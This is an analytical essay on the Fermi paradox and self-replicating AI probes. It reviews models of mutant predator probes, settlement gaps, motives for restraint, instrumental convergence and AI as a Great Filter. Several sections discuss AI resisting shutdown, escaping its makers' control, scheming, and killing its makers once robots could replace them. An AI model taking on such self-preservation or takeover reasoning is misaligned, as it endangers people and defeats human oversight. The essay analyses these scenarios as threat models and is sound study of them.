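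Wiley doubts that predators could catch the probes at the front of the expansion, because chasing another craft between the stars would be very hard and predators also have to stop to build copies. Predators that arise on one side of the expansion cannot overtake probes leaving on the other. They could still block the way to the region beyond them, which Wiley calls a predator shadow. If enough of them arose all around the home star, they might enclose the whole expansion, but probes from other civilisations could still visit the places it missed.

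Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated both kinds of probe on a network of 500 stars. He used the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists apply to animals such as foxes and rabbits. Without the terms for travel between stars, they are

d*R*/d*t* = *b_R* *R* (1 − *R*/*K*) − *d_R* *R* *P*

d*P*/d*t* = *b_P* *R* *P* − *d_P* *P*

where *R* and *P* are the numbers of prey and predators at a star, in thousands, and *t* is in millions of years. The prey multiply at the rate *b_R* until they approach *K*, the most that the star's resources can support. Predation removes prey at a rate set by *d_R* and adds predators at a rate set by *b_P*. Predators die off at the rate *d_P*.

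In his main run, *b_R* is 0.6, *d_R* is 1.33, *b_P* and *d_P* are both 1, and *K* is 20. The predator and prey populations rise and fall in turn until the swings fade. Leaving travel aside, they settle where predator births equal deaths, at *R* = *d_P*/*b_P* = 1, which means 1,000 prey and about 430 predators at each star. The predators hold the prey to a twentieth of the 20,000 that each star could support, but about half a million remain across the network.

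With far less travel between the stars, the totals across the network took 200 to 400 million years to settle, but ended up much the same. When Forgan let growth rates, resources or migration differ from star to star, the totals kept oscillating but the prey survived in large numbers. He judged predation "weak at best" as an explanation. He added in Universe Today's *Maybe Self-Replicating Robot Probes are Destroying Each Other* that this seemed to hold however hungry he assumed the predators were.

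The number of survivors depends on the rates he picked. Predators a hundred times better at turning prey into more predators would leave only ten prey at each star. The equations also allow a population to fall to a fraction of one probe and then recover, whereas real probes would die out at that star. But others could arrive from neighbouring stars, and even ten probes at every star would make their absence here puzzling. The predators are probes too, so they raise the same puzzle.

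Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, added something that Forgan's equations lack. Foxes starve without rabbits, but a mutant probe could probably still mine. Their equations for the original probes *x* and the mutants *y* are

d*x*/d*t* = *αx* − *βxy* − *Bx*

d*y*/d*t* = *δxy* − *γy* + *Ay* + *Bx*

The originals multiply at the rate *α*, and a fraction *B* of them mutates per unit of time. Predation removes originals at the rate *βxy* and adds mutants at the rate *δxy*. The mutants also multiply by mining, at the rate *A*, and die at the rate *γ*.

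In the worked case, *α* is 1, *β* 0.5, *γ* 0.2, *δ* 0.1, *A* 0.95 and *B* 0.01. The mutants soon drive the originals to extinction and then grow exponentially at a rate of *A* − *γ* = 0.75. The total population therefore keeps growing, but more slowly than the rate of 1 the originals would have had without mutants. Chen and colleagues expect that any new predators arising among the mutants would take over in the same way.

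This result holds whenever *A* is greater than *γ*. If the mutation also destroyed the ability to mine, the predators would depend on their prey, and the two populations would oscillate or level off, much as they do in Forgan's simulation. Chen and colleagues warn that a safety device could make such a mutation more likely. A "kill" code might stop a copy from gathering materials once it no longer recognised the original probes as its own kind. This would link recognition to mining, so one mutation might damage both. Anyone who wanted the probes to spread should therefore keep the two functions separate.

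Their equations don't account for where the probes are. Mutant probes that stopped travelling could strip one region, but by Wiley's argument the probes at the front would already have moved on.

Predation could explain the empty Solar System only if it stopped every expansion that any civilisation ever launched. Mutations happen by chance, so an expansion could escape being stopped if its first predator appeared late. Capable AI would make containment even less likely because, as Wiley argues, an intelligent probe should notice when one of its offspring is badly abnormal. Intelligence would help the predators too, but predators able to mine, travel and copy themselves should also have reached Earth by now.

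### Regions that nobody reaches

Even without faults or predators, the spread might miss some places. Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, compared colonisation to percolation, the way a liquid seeps through a porous material. In the model, ships have a maximum range, so each colony can reach only a few stars. A new colony sends out colonists of its own with probability *P*, and otherwise never does.

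Such a spread continues only if *P* exceeds a critical value. Landis thought a typical colony would have about five stars within range. Its settlers came from one of them, which leaves four. If fewer than one of these four, on average, becomes a colony that sends out colonies of its own, the expansion dies out, so *P* must be above a quarter. The true threshold is higher, because neighbouring colonies compete for the same stars. On a cubic grid, where every site has six neighbours, the same reasoning gives a fifth, but the actual threshold is about 0.31.

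Below the threshold, colonies that have lost interest in expanding eventually form a shell around those that still want to. Above it, the spread can continue without limit, but similar shells enclose empty pockets within the colonised region. Earth could lie beyond the outer shell or in one of the pockets. Landis set *P* at a third, and when Wiley simulated that value on a cubic grid, the spread stopped.

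The shells last only if the colonies in them never change. When Wiley let colonies die after a while, the shells opened and the expansion spread past them, though it could also stop if colonies died too soon. When he instead gave every colony a 1 per cent chance per time step of gaining or losing interest in expansion, the gaps filled.

The stars themselves also move. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, included this motion and assumed that settlers can use only a fraction *f* of star systems. Caleb Scharf, who suggested that Earth might lie in an empty stretch between clumps of settled worlds, was one of the group. They measure how well connected the usable systems are by

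*η* = *f* *ρ* *d*³

where *ρ* is the density of stars and *d* the range of a ship. Near the Sun, a range of ten light-years makes *η* equal to 2.3*f*. If the stars stood still, settlers could reach practically every usable system once *η* exceeded about 0.88, which at this range means that at least 38 per cent of systems must be usable. With fewer, the spread would stall. Because stars drift past one another, however, new systems keep coming within range, and the settled region crosses the Galaxy in 300 million years at most.

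A galaxy that settlers have crossed need not stay full, because settlements can die. If *X* is the settled share of the usable systems, then

d*X*/d*t* = *X*(1 − *X*)/*T_l* − *X*/*T_s*

where *T_l* is the average time between chances to launch and *T_s* is how long a settlement remains able to launch. Births and deaths balance at *X* = 1 − *T_l*/*T_s*. The chance that a usable system goes unsettled for a time *t* is then exp(−*Xt*/*T_l*).

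Suppose that 3 per cent of systems are usable, settlements last a million years, and ships have a range of ten light-years and fly at a hundredth of the speed of light. *T_l* is then about 350,000 years, and about 65 per cent of the usable systems are settled at any time. A usable system has roughly a one-in-ten chance of going a million years without settlers.

Longer gaps appear when settlements usually die before another usable system comes within range. The formula predicts that all settlements then die out, but in the simulations some survived where usable systems lay close enough together to be repeatedly resettled from one another. In one run, a few clusters of some tens of systems persisted among large empty regions, and a given system had about an 89 per cent chance of going a million years unsettled. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues conclude that Fact A is compatible with a galaxy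 that contains other starfaring civilisations. For Earth to be in such a gap, usable worlds must be scarce, settlements must usually die before another usable world comes within range, and the Solar System must lie outside the clusters.

They chose a million years to suit the length of their simulations, and argued that older settlements might leave no obvious trace on Earth. Over ten million years, however, the one-in-ten chance falls to less than one in a hundred million. If the odds stayed the same from one million years to the next, the 89 per cent chance would fall to about 31 per cent.

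Machines would close most of these gaps, because they need raw materials rather than habitable worlds. Kowald notes that any small moon or asteroid could supply these materials, and that probes, unlike colonists, would not question their mission. Ellery expects probes to look for places with enough heavy elements, which would rule out some old, metal-poor stars. But if probes can use more than 38 per cent of systems, a range of ten light-years is enough to connect practically all of them, even if the stars did not drift. Suppose that probes could use every system, took 1,000 years to build the next probe, and left outposts that lasted only 10,000 years. By the same formulas, about 90 per cent of systems would be occupied at any time, and the chance of a system staying empty for a million years would be practically zero.

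A shortage of habitable worlds could hold back many species at once, regardless of their motives. But a species with longer-range ships or longer-lived settlements would face smaller gaps, and Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues acknowledge that the fastest-expanding settlements would probably dominate the spread. Any civilisation with capable AI could avoid the shortage by sending machines. Gaps are therefore a much better explanation for the absence of visitors if nobody can build such AI.

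## Why an AI able to spread might choose not to

A civilisation with capable AI could overcome most of the obstacles that hold back living settlers, but it might choose not to. The arguments that it would make this choice assume that somebody can build the machines. They are against the last of the five premises, that at least one sender, or its AI, wants the machines to spread.

### Fear of the machines

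Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983) that a prudent civilisation would never build an interstellar replicator, because the machines could keep doubling after they had explored enough. A seed factory of 433 tons, the mass NASA's team gave for Freitas's design, would need about 118 doublings to equal the mass of all the stars and gas in the Milky Way. Distance would slow the later doublings, but only a working control would stop them. Sagan and Newman therefore thought that civilisations would forbid such machines, and that the most advanced would want to destroy any they found.

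The physicist Gregory Benford had made a similar case a year earlier, in a letter that *Physics Today* printed alongside Ornstein's reply to Tipler. He wrote that cosmic rays would alter the probes' programs, and that the altered machines might compete with their makers for raw materials or even return to destroy the biosphere. A society able to plan a thousand years ahead would foresee this before it launched any probes.

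Tipler's built-in controls work well against cosmic-ray damage to a probe's instructions, since the probe can check them against several stored copies. They work less well if a machine of human-level intelligence has intact instructions but draws conclusions from them that its makers did not expect.

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, accepts that uncontrolled replication is dangerous but denies that this rules out sending probes. By his rough count, a civilisation that sent one ordinary probe a year could visit every star within 100 light-years in 10,000 years of launches. It could also let each probe make two or three copies, while keeping the power to shut them down. Ivliev calls this bounded growth, but if each probe makes more than one successful copy, their number grows exponentially until something stops it. A radio order to stop would easily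 overtake probes flying at a hundredth of the speed of light. The makers would then be safe only if every copy obeyed the order, which Sagan and Newman doubted.

Benford proposed a compromise in which the machines stay within a few hundred parsecs of home. He imagined thousands of these "spheres of self-interest" in the Galaxy, with little overlap. But a thousand spheres with a radius of 300 parsecs (about 1,000 light-years) would cover about 40 per cent of the Galaxy's disc if none overlapped, so Earth would have a fair chance of lying inside one. This limit therefore explains why Earth is unvisited only if such civilisations are much rarer than Benford supposed.

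### Motives a machine might lack

Other readers of *Physics Today* thought that nobody would bother to send probes. Frank Drake objected to Tipler's "readiness to assume the possible to be the inevitable". He calculated that one fast probe would take as much energy as the United States used in a century, and thought a civilisation would sooner build cities on its oceans and gardens at its poles. Michael Gerver, a plasma physicist, estimated a chance of less than one in ten billion that any given species would pay 30 billion dollars for results 10,000 years away.

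In his reply, Tipler pointed out that the energy would come from nuclear explosions behind the craft, not from power stations. A fast probe would cost about 100 trillion dollars at the fuel prices of the day. He expected that after four centuries of falling prices and economic growth, this would be no harder to afford than one to a hundred billion dollars was in 1982, when the American defence budget was 200 billion. His reply does not address the wait, but a machine with no natural lifespan might not mind waiting, and Gerver based his estimate on humans, who live about eighty years.

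The astronomer Sergey Popov argues that an AI may have less reason than humans to settle the Galaxy, according to Ivliev's summary of an article Popov published in May 2026 in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*. Popov expects that as a civilisation becomes too complex for its members to steer, they will hand more and more strategic decisions to AI. If they wanted to settle the Galaxy mainly for prestige or romance, a rational AI will drop the plan. Human spaceflight gives this some support, since the United States funded the Moon landings because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, and nobody went back for half a century after they ended.

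But rationality only affects how an agent pursues its goals. An AI whose makers cared about glory might pursue glory efficiently. Even if it gave up glory and empire, it could still want scientific data or insurance against disaster. Ivliev's main objection is that Popov's argument doesn't address these motives.

In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggest that electronic minds usually replace their biological makers and may then last for billions of years. Natural selection favoured organisms with an urge to survive and multiply. Designed machines need not inherit that urge, so they "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all" and may live quietly and contemplate.

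An AI that never copies itself could plausibly stay free of natural selection and prefer contemplation to travel. But selection needs only copies that vary, pass on their differences and multiply at different rates, and a population of replicating probes would meet all three conditions unless its error correction were perfect. Copies that liked travelling would leave more descendants in new systems than copies that liked to contemplate. So the machines can stay free of selection only by not spreading, and a single replicator would start it again. Rees and Livio conclude that humans "will not be able to fathom their motives or intentions". If so, we can't assume that all of the machines would be contemplative.

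Daniel Vallström, a mathematician, accepts that AIs would evolve but does not think evolution would drive them to colonise the galaxy. In a preprint described by Williams (2023) in *Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?*, he treats morality as an adaptation to problems of cooperation. He argues that evolving AIs would face the same problems and so come to trade and share. Each addition to their resources would also be worth less to them than the last, so they would see no point in taking a whole galaxy. Vallström adds that evolution does not always favour fast breeding, and that annual human births peaked in 2012. He also thinks an advanced society would gain little from contact, and that we would hardly blame one for failing to help the Neanderthals.

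An AI that gets diminishing returns from resources could still have reason to spread. Suppose it values each doubling of its resources equally, so that the billionth star is worth very little to it. Going from one star to the Galaxy's 100 billion would still give it about 37 doublings, and since the probes copy themselves, the AI would have to build only the first few. Vallström's argument works only if the value of more resources stops rising altogether or the risks outweigh it. Cooperation is no reason to leave an empty system alone, because there is nobody there to cooperate with, and the Neanderthal comparison is a better explanation for silence than for untouched asteroids.

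Vallström suggests that AIs might prepare for the distant future, when usable energy runs out, by gathering galaxies into larger clusters or altering how stars form. Such projects would give them strong reasons to spread beyond their home.

### Waiting, shrinking and keeping out of the way

Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017 that advanced civilisations are asleep. Their aestivation hypothesis, named after the summer dormancy of some animals, starts from Landauer's principle, which sets the least energy that a computer must give off as heat to erase one bit of information:

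*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings that take up the heat. Space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. If it eventually cools to around 10⁻³⁰ degrees, the same store of energy will pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. A civilisation that wanted to do as much computing as possible should therefore save its energy and wait.

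Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that a computer can transfer its disorder to anything not yet fully disordered, instead of releasing it into the sky. A row of memory cells all set to zero, for example, can take up one bit of disorder per cell at any temperature. The universe today is full of matter that is far from maximum disorder. This matter can take up as much disorder now as it could later, so the huge gain from waiting disappears.

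Even without this reply, aestivation would be an odd explanation for the absence of probes. Sandberg and his colleagues assumed that the sleeping civilisation had first expanded over a large volume and could hold it against others. It might leave guards while it slept, but it would still have to hide or remove its machines to keep them from being seen.

John Smart's transcension hypothesis, published in 2012, is that advanced minds turn inward. Computers tend to become faster and more efficient as their parts get smaller and closer together, and Smart expects civilisations to follow this trend towards ever denser machines until they leave the visible universe. Communication delays give the idea some support. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, sending a message to a star ten light-years away and getting a reply would feel like 20 million years, so a colony there could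 contribute almost nothing to its thinking.

A distant copy could still survive a disaster that destroyed the original, even if the connection between them were slow. As Ivliev argues, a civilisation can put nearly all its resources into dense computers at home and a tiny fraction into backups elsewhere. Computing at home would rule out these backups only if it were the better use of every unit of energy. Ćirković's contrast between an empire and a city-state, which Williams also describes, has the same weakness as an explanation, because a society that prefers improving its home to enlarging its territory may still send out a few scouts.

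Under the zoo hypothesis, which the astronomer John Ball put forward in 1973, extraterrestrials could be interested in other stars and still leave Earth alone. A contributor to Centauri Dreams' *Exploring the Contact Paradox* (2020) suggests that "maybe they are here but hidden", watching us. Before Ball, the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had wondered whether older civilisations considered humanity unready for contact. A society that valued living planets might well protect them, and might learn more from one it had not disturbed.

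The keepers could protect the Earth and still use the asteroids, though. For this explanation to work, they must have put the whole Solar System off limits or hidden their works there well, even when the Earth had only microbes and, as Tipler noted, there was nobody to hide from. If there are several civilisations, they must all respect the same reserve.

### Why most goals favour expansion

Each argument for restraint names a goal that an AI might lack. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro instead asked what an AI would do whatever its goal was. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and matter, and an AI will not reach its goal if somebody switches it off. So a capable AI would tend to seek resources and protect itself even if nobody gave it those aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and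 called it instrumental convergence.

Suppose an AI's only goal is to prove one theorem. After it finds a proof, further resources still have a little value as long as they can raise the chance of success. The AI cannot be completely certain that the proof is free of errors, and another computer would let it check again.

Omohundro and Bostrom give good reason to expect that many AIs would expand, but not that all would. An AI's goal can include a rule against taking resources beyond a certain distance. An AI might also stop once it is 99.9 per cent certain that it has achieved its goal. Or it might care less about results the later they come. If it discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, a benefit 1,000 years away is worth about one 23,000th of the same benefit today, so few interstellar projects would be worthwhile.

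Ivliev applies the same reasoning to backups and puts it as an inequality. Sending them is rational, he says, if

*pV* > *c*

where *p* is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would wipe out a civilisation confined to one place, *V* is the value that it sets on its own survival and on preserving its knowledge and living heritage, and *c* is the cost of the backups as a share of its total energy budget. For the comparison to make sense, *V* has to be in the same units as *c*. One can measure it as the share of a billion years' energy that the civilisation would give up to be sure of surviving.

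Ivliev works with a 10-kilogram probe, which at a hundredth of the speed of light has 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, about what a square kilometre of solar collector near the Earth's orbit receives in nine hours. Ten kilograms is very little for a factory, so a fairer test uses Freitas's 433-ton seed, which at the same speed has about 2 × 10¹⁸ joules. With a thousand times as much allowed for fuel, braking and waste, 10,000 seeds would need 2 × 10²⁵ joules. A civilisation using 10¹⁶ watts, the lower end of Ivliev's range for one that commands the energy of a planet, would use about 3 × 10³² joules in a billion years. The fraction needed for the seeds, *c*, is then about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If *p* is 1 per cent and *V* is 1, *pV* is 0.01, more than 100,000 times *c*.

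The condition seems very easy to meet only under several assumptions, one of which is that the civilisation is patient. A civilisation that cares only about the next century would spend more than half its budget for that period on the same programme, to insure against a risk of about one in a billion. Ivliev writes that a risk-averse agent needs only a non-zero *p* and a finite *V*, but *p* has to be larger than *c*/*V*, and for a short-sighted agent it may not be.

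Adding backups as insurance also stops being worthwhile long before the Galaxy is full. Suppose each site has an independent 1 per cent chance of destruction per billion years. One backup cuts the chance of losing everything from one in 100 to one in 10,000, and a second cuts it to one in a million. Given the resources each seed takes in the example, the fifth backup is still worth making and the sixth is not. Some dangers, such as a war or an error common to all copies, would strike several sites together. These dangers justify more backups placed further apart, but not obviously a hundred billion of them.

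The most serious omission is the risk from the backups themselves. Let *r* be the chance, over the same billion years, that a copy turns into a rival and destroys what its makers valued. If the backups otherwise work perfectly, the condition becomes roughly

(*p* − *r*)*V* > *c*

If *p* is 1 per cent and *r* is half a per cent, sending them is clearly worthwhile. If *r* is 2 per cent, sending them is irrational however small *c* is, because it causes more losses than it prevents. Sagan and Newman's fear amounts to a claim that *r* is larger than *p*. Nobody knows either number, and a small *c* does not show which is larger.

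A civilisation can keep *r* low by sending archives that cannot mine or launch anything, but these will not spread, because spreading requires each outpost to launch further probes. An outpost would have a reason to launch them if it cared about its own survival separately from that of its makers, but it would then already be something like a rival. Insurance is therefore a strong reason to build a few outposts near home, but a weak reason to put machines at every star.

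Another motive Ivliev proposes is the close study of inhabited worlds. Curiosity gives an AI more reason to travel than archiving does, because a second living planet would hold things nobody has seen before, while a second archive would mostly repeat the first. The Earth's air has contained oxygen for more than two billion years, and a distant astronomer could have detected it. NASA plans to look for the same sign elsewhere with a telescope called the Habitable Worlds Observatory. A civilisation that wanted only to observe rare biospheres would have had reason to choose the Earth, though Ivliev expects its machines to be hard to see.

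### One exception is enough

Each proposed motive for restraint fits at least some possible minds, but all of them face Hart's objection that such a motive must hold for every species at all times. Machines make this objection harder to answer, because one small group can launch a replicator that then spreads without further help. Restraint must therefore also hold for every faction and every AI within each civilisation, including any AI that had destroyed its makers.

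Whether choice can explain the absence of any lasting spread depends on how many groups could start one and how long they have to do so. If 10,000 independent groups each have one chance in 1,000 of starting a lasting spread, the chance that none of them does is about 0.005 per cent. If there are only three groups, it is 99.7 per cent. A single civilisation that reconsidered every thousand years, with one chance in a million of deciding to launch each time, would have about a 63 per cent chance of launching within a billion years.

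These calculations assume that each decision is independent, which may not be true of AI. Omohundro expected capable AIs to protect their goals from change, since an AI with new goals would no longer pursue the old ones. An AI that governed a whole civilisation and had decided to stay home might never reconsider. A million decisions would then become one, although separate civilisations could still choose differently.

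AIs might agree on restraint if any sufficiently intelligent mind would deduce it, as it would a theorem. Popov and Smart come close to claiming this. But Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and two minds that reason perfectly from different goals can reach different decisions. Ivliev thinks that rational AI may sharpen differences in values. Even if intelligence did lead to restraint, a civilisation might launch a replicator before it had built anything wise enough to advise against it, because the simplest replicator could probably do without human-level intelligence in most subjects.

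Ivliev concludes that no old civilisation within reach ever became able to use AI to run industry in space. He prefers this explanation because it does not require separate civilisations to all make the same choice. That is a good reason only if there were many such civilisations.

### A power that stops everyone else

Restraint could be imposed. If the first civilisation to spread forbade others to follow, that single decision would explain the behaviour of every later one. Sagan and Newman's advanced civilisations would have a motive, since they have an interest in destroying replicators. So would a civilisation that kept Earth as a zoo, or one that lay dormant and wanted to protect its fuel. This is the best answer to Hart's objection, because it works whatever later civilisations want.

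The first civilisation could easily have had a long enough lead, since its probes might cross the Galaxy in about 11 million years and the second civilisation would probably arise long after they had finished.

Enforcement at a distance is much harder. Suppose that a forbidden probe leaves a star *d* light-years from the nearest guard and flies directly away at speed *v*. The guard sees the launch *d* years later and sends an interceptor at speed *u*, with both speeds as fractions of the speed of light. Interception comes at a time

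*t* = *d*(1 + *u*) / (*u* − *v*)

years after the launch. If the guard is 10 light-years away and the interceptor flies at half the speed of light, it catches a probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light after about 38 years. The probe has then gone less than 4 light-years and has probably not reached another star. From 1,000 light-years away the pursuit takes 3,750 years, which is time for the probe to make several stops and leave copies. A probe nearly as fast as the interceptor would escape for much longer in either case. An effective guard therefore needs a station at nearly every star, or at least near every planet where a civilisation might arise.

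Each station also has to decide alone, because one 50,000 light-years from headquarters would wait 100,000 years for an answer. Error correction could preserve a fixed rule that long, such as an order to destroy any replicator that leaves its home system. But a fixed rule may fail against a launch disguised as a comet, or against a civilisation that has studied the stations. If the enforcer gave the stations enough freedom to handle such cases, it would have to solve the same control problem that made it distrust everyone else's machines. The stations could disagree, and one that changed its mind could start the spread it was there to prevent.

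Humans have never launched a self-replicating probe, so the lack of interference on Earth so far is not evidence against a power that stops such probes. But to stop one in time, that power would probably need a station within a few light-years of the Sun.

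## Whether AI ends civilisations before they send anything

If every civilisation died before it could launch a probe, none would reach Earth, even if nobody had forbidden probes or decided against them. The astronomer Michael Garrett suggested in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that AI kills these civilisations. His suggestion would explain the lack of radio signals much better than the lack of machines, because an AI that killed its makers might be able to travel without them.

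### AI before a second planet

Garrett assumes that technological civilisations develop AI early, followed by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than its makers. Progress in AI depends mainly on data and computing power and can be very fast. Settling another planet is slower because of limits on energy and materials and problems of health and government. He thinks humans could have superintelligence within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement elsewhere may take many decades or centuries. If other species develop in the same order, each faces the dangers of AI while all its members still live on one planet.

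Garrett warns that rival groups may use AI as a weapon before it is superintelligent, and that the speed of its decisions could turn a conflict into a nuclear war. Once AI is superintelligent, it might consider its makers a waste of energy and space and kill them with an engineered virus. Garrett argues that settling several planets would reduce both dangers, since the other settlements could survive a disaster on one planet and learn from it. Distance would protect them better from a war or a virus than from a hostile program, which could reach Mars by radio in under half an hour.

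From this he estimates that a civilisation sends radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. He puts this lifetime, *L*, into the Drake equation:

*N* = *R* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*ₜ × *L*

*N* is the number of civilisations in the Galaxy now sending radio signals, and *R* is the number of stars that form each year. The next four factors are the same as in Tipler's formula, and *f*ₜ is the share of intelligent species that develop advanced technology. Garrett takes the product of the first three factors to be about 0.1. He also uses 0.1 for the product of the next three, an optimistic value that astronomers often assume, though he notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. *N* is then about 0.01 × *L*, or one to two civilisations.

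So few civilisations would be very hard to find by radio, but civilisations could last longer than this and we might still have heard nothing. *Constraining the lifespan of intelligent technological civilization in the galaxy* (2026) concludes that if intelligent life is common, the lack of contact limits lifetimes to about 5,000 years under its most optimistic assumptions. In Garrett's formula, that lifetime would give 50 civilisations, which radio telescopes could easily have missed too, since they observe only a small part of the sky at a time. Garrett's shorter figure depends on a forecast about AI and space settlement, and his only example is humanity, which has neither built superintelligence nor settled beyond Earth.

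A civilisation could also fall silent without dying. *SETI's blind spot* (2026), on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, supposes that technology grows exponentially at a rate *α* and that our instruments can detect it only between two levels, *K*_min and *K*_max. The detectable period is then

*τ* = ln(*K*_max / *K*_min) / *α*

This period lasts about 100 years if technology doubles about every five years, and under 20 years if it grows seven times faster. This explanation accounts for the silence as well as Garrett's does, but it makes the absence of probes more puzzling, because a civilisation that survives has more time to launch them.

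*N* also excludes civilisations that have died. A civilisation's radio signals stop when it dies, but its probes could keep copying themselves, so an explanation for the missing probes has to cover every civilisation that ever lived. Garrett's values imply one new civilisation every 100 years, or 50 million in the past five billion years. For even a 50 per cent chance that none of them started a lasting spread of probes, each must have had less than about one chance in 70 million of doing so. If the product of the three biological and technological factors were 10⁻⁹ instead of 0.1, a civilisation would arise only once in ten billion years, and Garrett's AI filter would hardly be needed to explain the missing probes.

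### The fatal singularity

In *Why the silence of aliens could be due to artificial intelligence*, Adrien, writing for the news site Techno-Science, describes a simulation of technological civilisations over billions of years and gives its source as *Acta Astronautica*, the journal that published Garrett's paper. In one scenario, a civilisation builds a superintelligent AI that uses up all available resources in its pursuit of efficiency, and biological society collapses. The researchers call this a "fatal technological singularity". It comes within a few thousand years, before the civilisation can send lasting signals. A few civilisations may learn to control their AI, and these could colonise the Galaxy.

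Adrien does not report how likely the disaster is in the model or what share of civilisations avoids it. Without those figures, the simulation adds little to Garrett's argument, since any model in which AI nearly always kills its makers will produce a mostly silent galaxy. If one in a million of Garrett's 50 million civilisations survived, 50 would have been able to colonise the Galaxy. The researchers suggest that such survivors might use methods too different from ours for us to notice, but that explanation would work just as well if AI were harmless.

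The AI's behaviour is also odd. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that wanted all the energy it could get would find nearly all of it in space. Adrien says the signs of its activity would be visible from Earth but very brief, but he does not explain why an AI trying to secure its own survival would soon stop.

### A machine that outlives its makers

The same difficulty affects any account in which an AI kills its makers for purposes of its own:

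1. An AI destroys its makers and continues to pursue its own aims.
2. To continue, it must keep itself powered and repaired without them.
3. If it can do this at home, it already has many of the abilities that a replicating probe needs, and it can travel without air or food.
4. More energy and matter would help with most aims, so at least some of these AIs would spread.
5. If such disasters were common, machines from at least one of them should have reached Earth.

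An AI that destroyed its makers could still visit Earth, and it would be better suited to interstellar travel than they were. No such AI is known to be here. Robin Hanson made this point while warning that some catastrophe may lie ahead of humanity: "And this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible."

Lewis (2015) developed the remark in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* and recommended a much more detailed earlier article by Katja Grace. He argues that the more confident someone is that most civilisations fail after reaching our stage, the less they should blame AI that spreads. Someone who thinks such AI is the main danger should conclude that few civilisations ever get this far. AI could still be extremely dangerous and yet explain almost nothing about why space seems empty. For example, Lewis says, a planet might have one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing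 intelligent life, while intelligent life has only one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of superintelligence.

Garrett's own assumptions make the objection hard to avoid. He doubts that a superintelligence would need its makers, and he thinks a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space. He mentions the end of both the biological civilisation and its artificial successor, but war is the only way he describes for both to end. The virus he describes would leave the AI intact. An earlier proposal that AI is the filter has the same problem. Al-Sibai reports in *Paper Claims AI May Be a Civilization-Destroying “Great Filter”* that the proposal warns humans against revealing themselves to an extraterrestrial AI, which assumes that the AI still exists.

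If machines usually outlast their makers, they should be the Galaxy's typical inhabitants. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) reports a simulation based on a version of the Drake equation with random variation, in which artificial intelligence characterises the Milky Way in most runs. Many readers conclude from the absence of such machines that, in the words of a LessWrong post's title, *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*. A third possibility is that AI is easy to build and destroys its makers, but leaves nothing able to spread.

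### Disasters that leave nothing behind

A disaster caused by AI can explain the absence of self-replicating probes only if it happens before a civilisation has them. Ellery notes that any later disaster is irrelevant, because the probes can carry on alone. Ivliev accepts that AI may destroy a civilisation before it has such probes.

AI could destroy a civilisation as a weapon, without any aims of its own. The nuclear war Garrett describes would destroy computers and factories along with cities. That could well happen to some civilisations, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction. A process that ruins institutions worldwide still needs some further mechanism to kill every survivor.

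Survivors of a collapse can rebuild. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates civilisations that collapse and recover, and argues that a galaxy full of them could be mostly silent if each were active for only a small part of its life. But each recovery is another chance to launch probes. If a species rebuilt every 10,000 years and had a 1 per cent chance each time of launching a lasting replicator before collapsing again, it would have a 99 per cent chance of launching at least one within 4.6 million years. Recovery might be impossible if earlier generations had used up the easily mined fuel, or if an engineered plague had left no survivors. But some species may avoid nuclear war because they have a single government or live on a planet with little accessible uranium. Alexander (2014), in *Don't fear the Filter*, considers nuclear war an unlikely filter because a filter must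 stop almost every civilisation.

An AI could also kill its makers while it still depended on them. A program able to design a lethal virus may be unable to run a power station, and its computers would stop working soon after the people who maintained them died. This is conceivable on Earth, where AI is much better at writing software than at running mines. But an AI that understood its position and wanted to survive would wait until robots could replace its makers. Only an AI that misjudged its own needs or didn't care about surviving would kill them sooner. It is hard to believe that every civilisation built an AI like that, and that each one became able to kill a whole species before it could survive alone.

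If capable AI were impossible, the dangerous period would never end, because no AI could run an industry alone. Any AI that killed its makers would stop working without them. That would explain why no machine survived such a disaster, but to explain why no one has colonised Earth, AI would also have to kill every civilisation before any living crew left for another star.

Finally, an AI might have nothing left to do once its makers were gone. *The Gaia Filter*, a speculative post on LessWrong, warns about people with sincere ecological motives and AI that pursues goals without trying to preserve itself. If someone told such an AI to end industry's damage to living things, it might destroy the industry and the species responsible, and then stop. The goal would have to be unusually narrow, though, because an AI meant to keep the planet safe would need to survive to watch for asteroids and the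 next industrial species.

The post's author is nearly certain that a filter of this sort operates if scheming, the pursuit of hidden aims, is built into such AI. But a scheming AI could have many aims, and most of them would still be unfinished when its makers died. If 50 million civilisations each built a fatal AI, and only one in a million of those AIs had a lasting aim, about 50 would still have a reason to continue.

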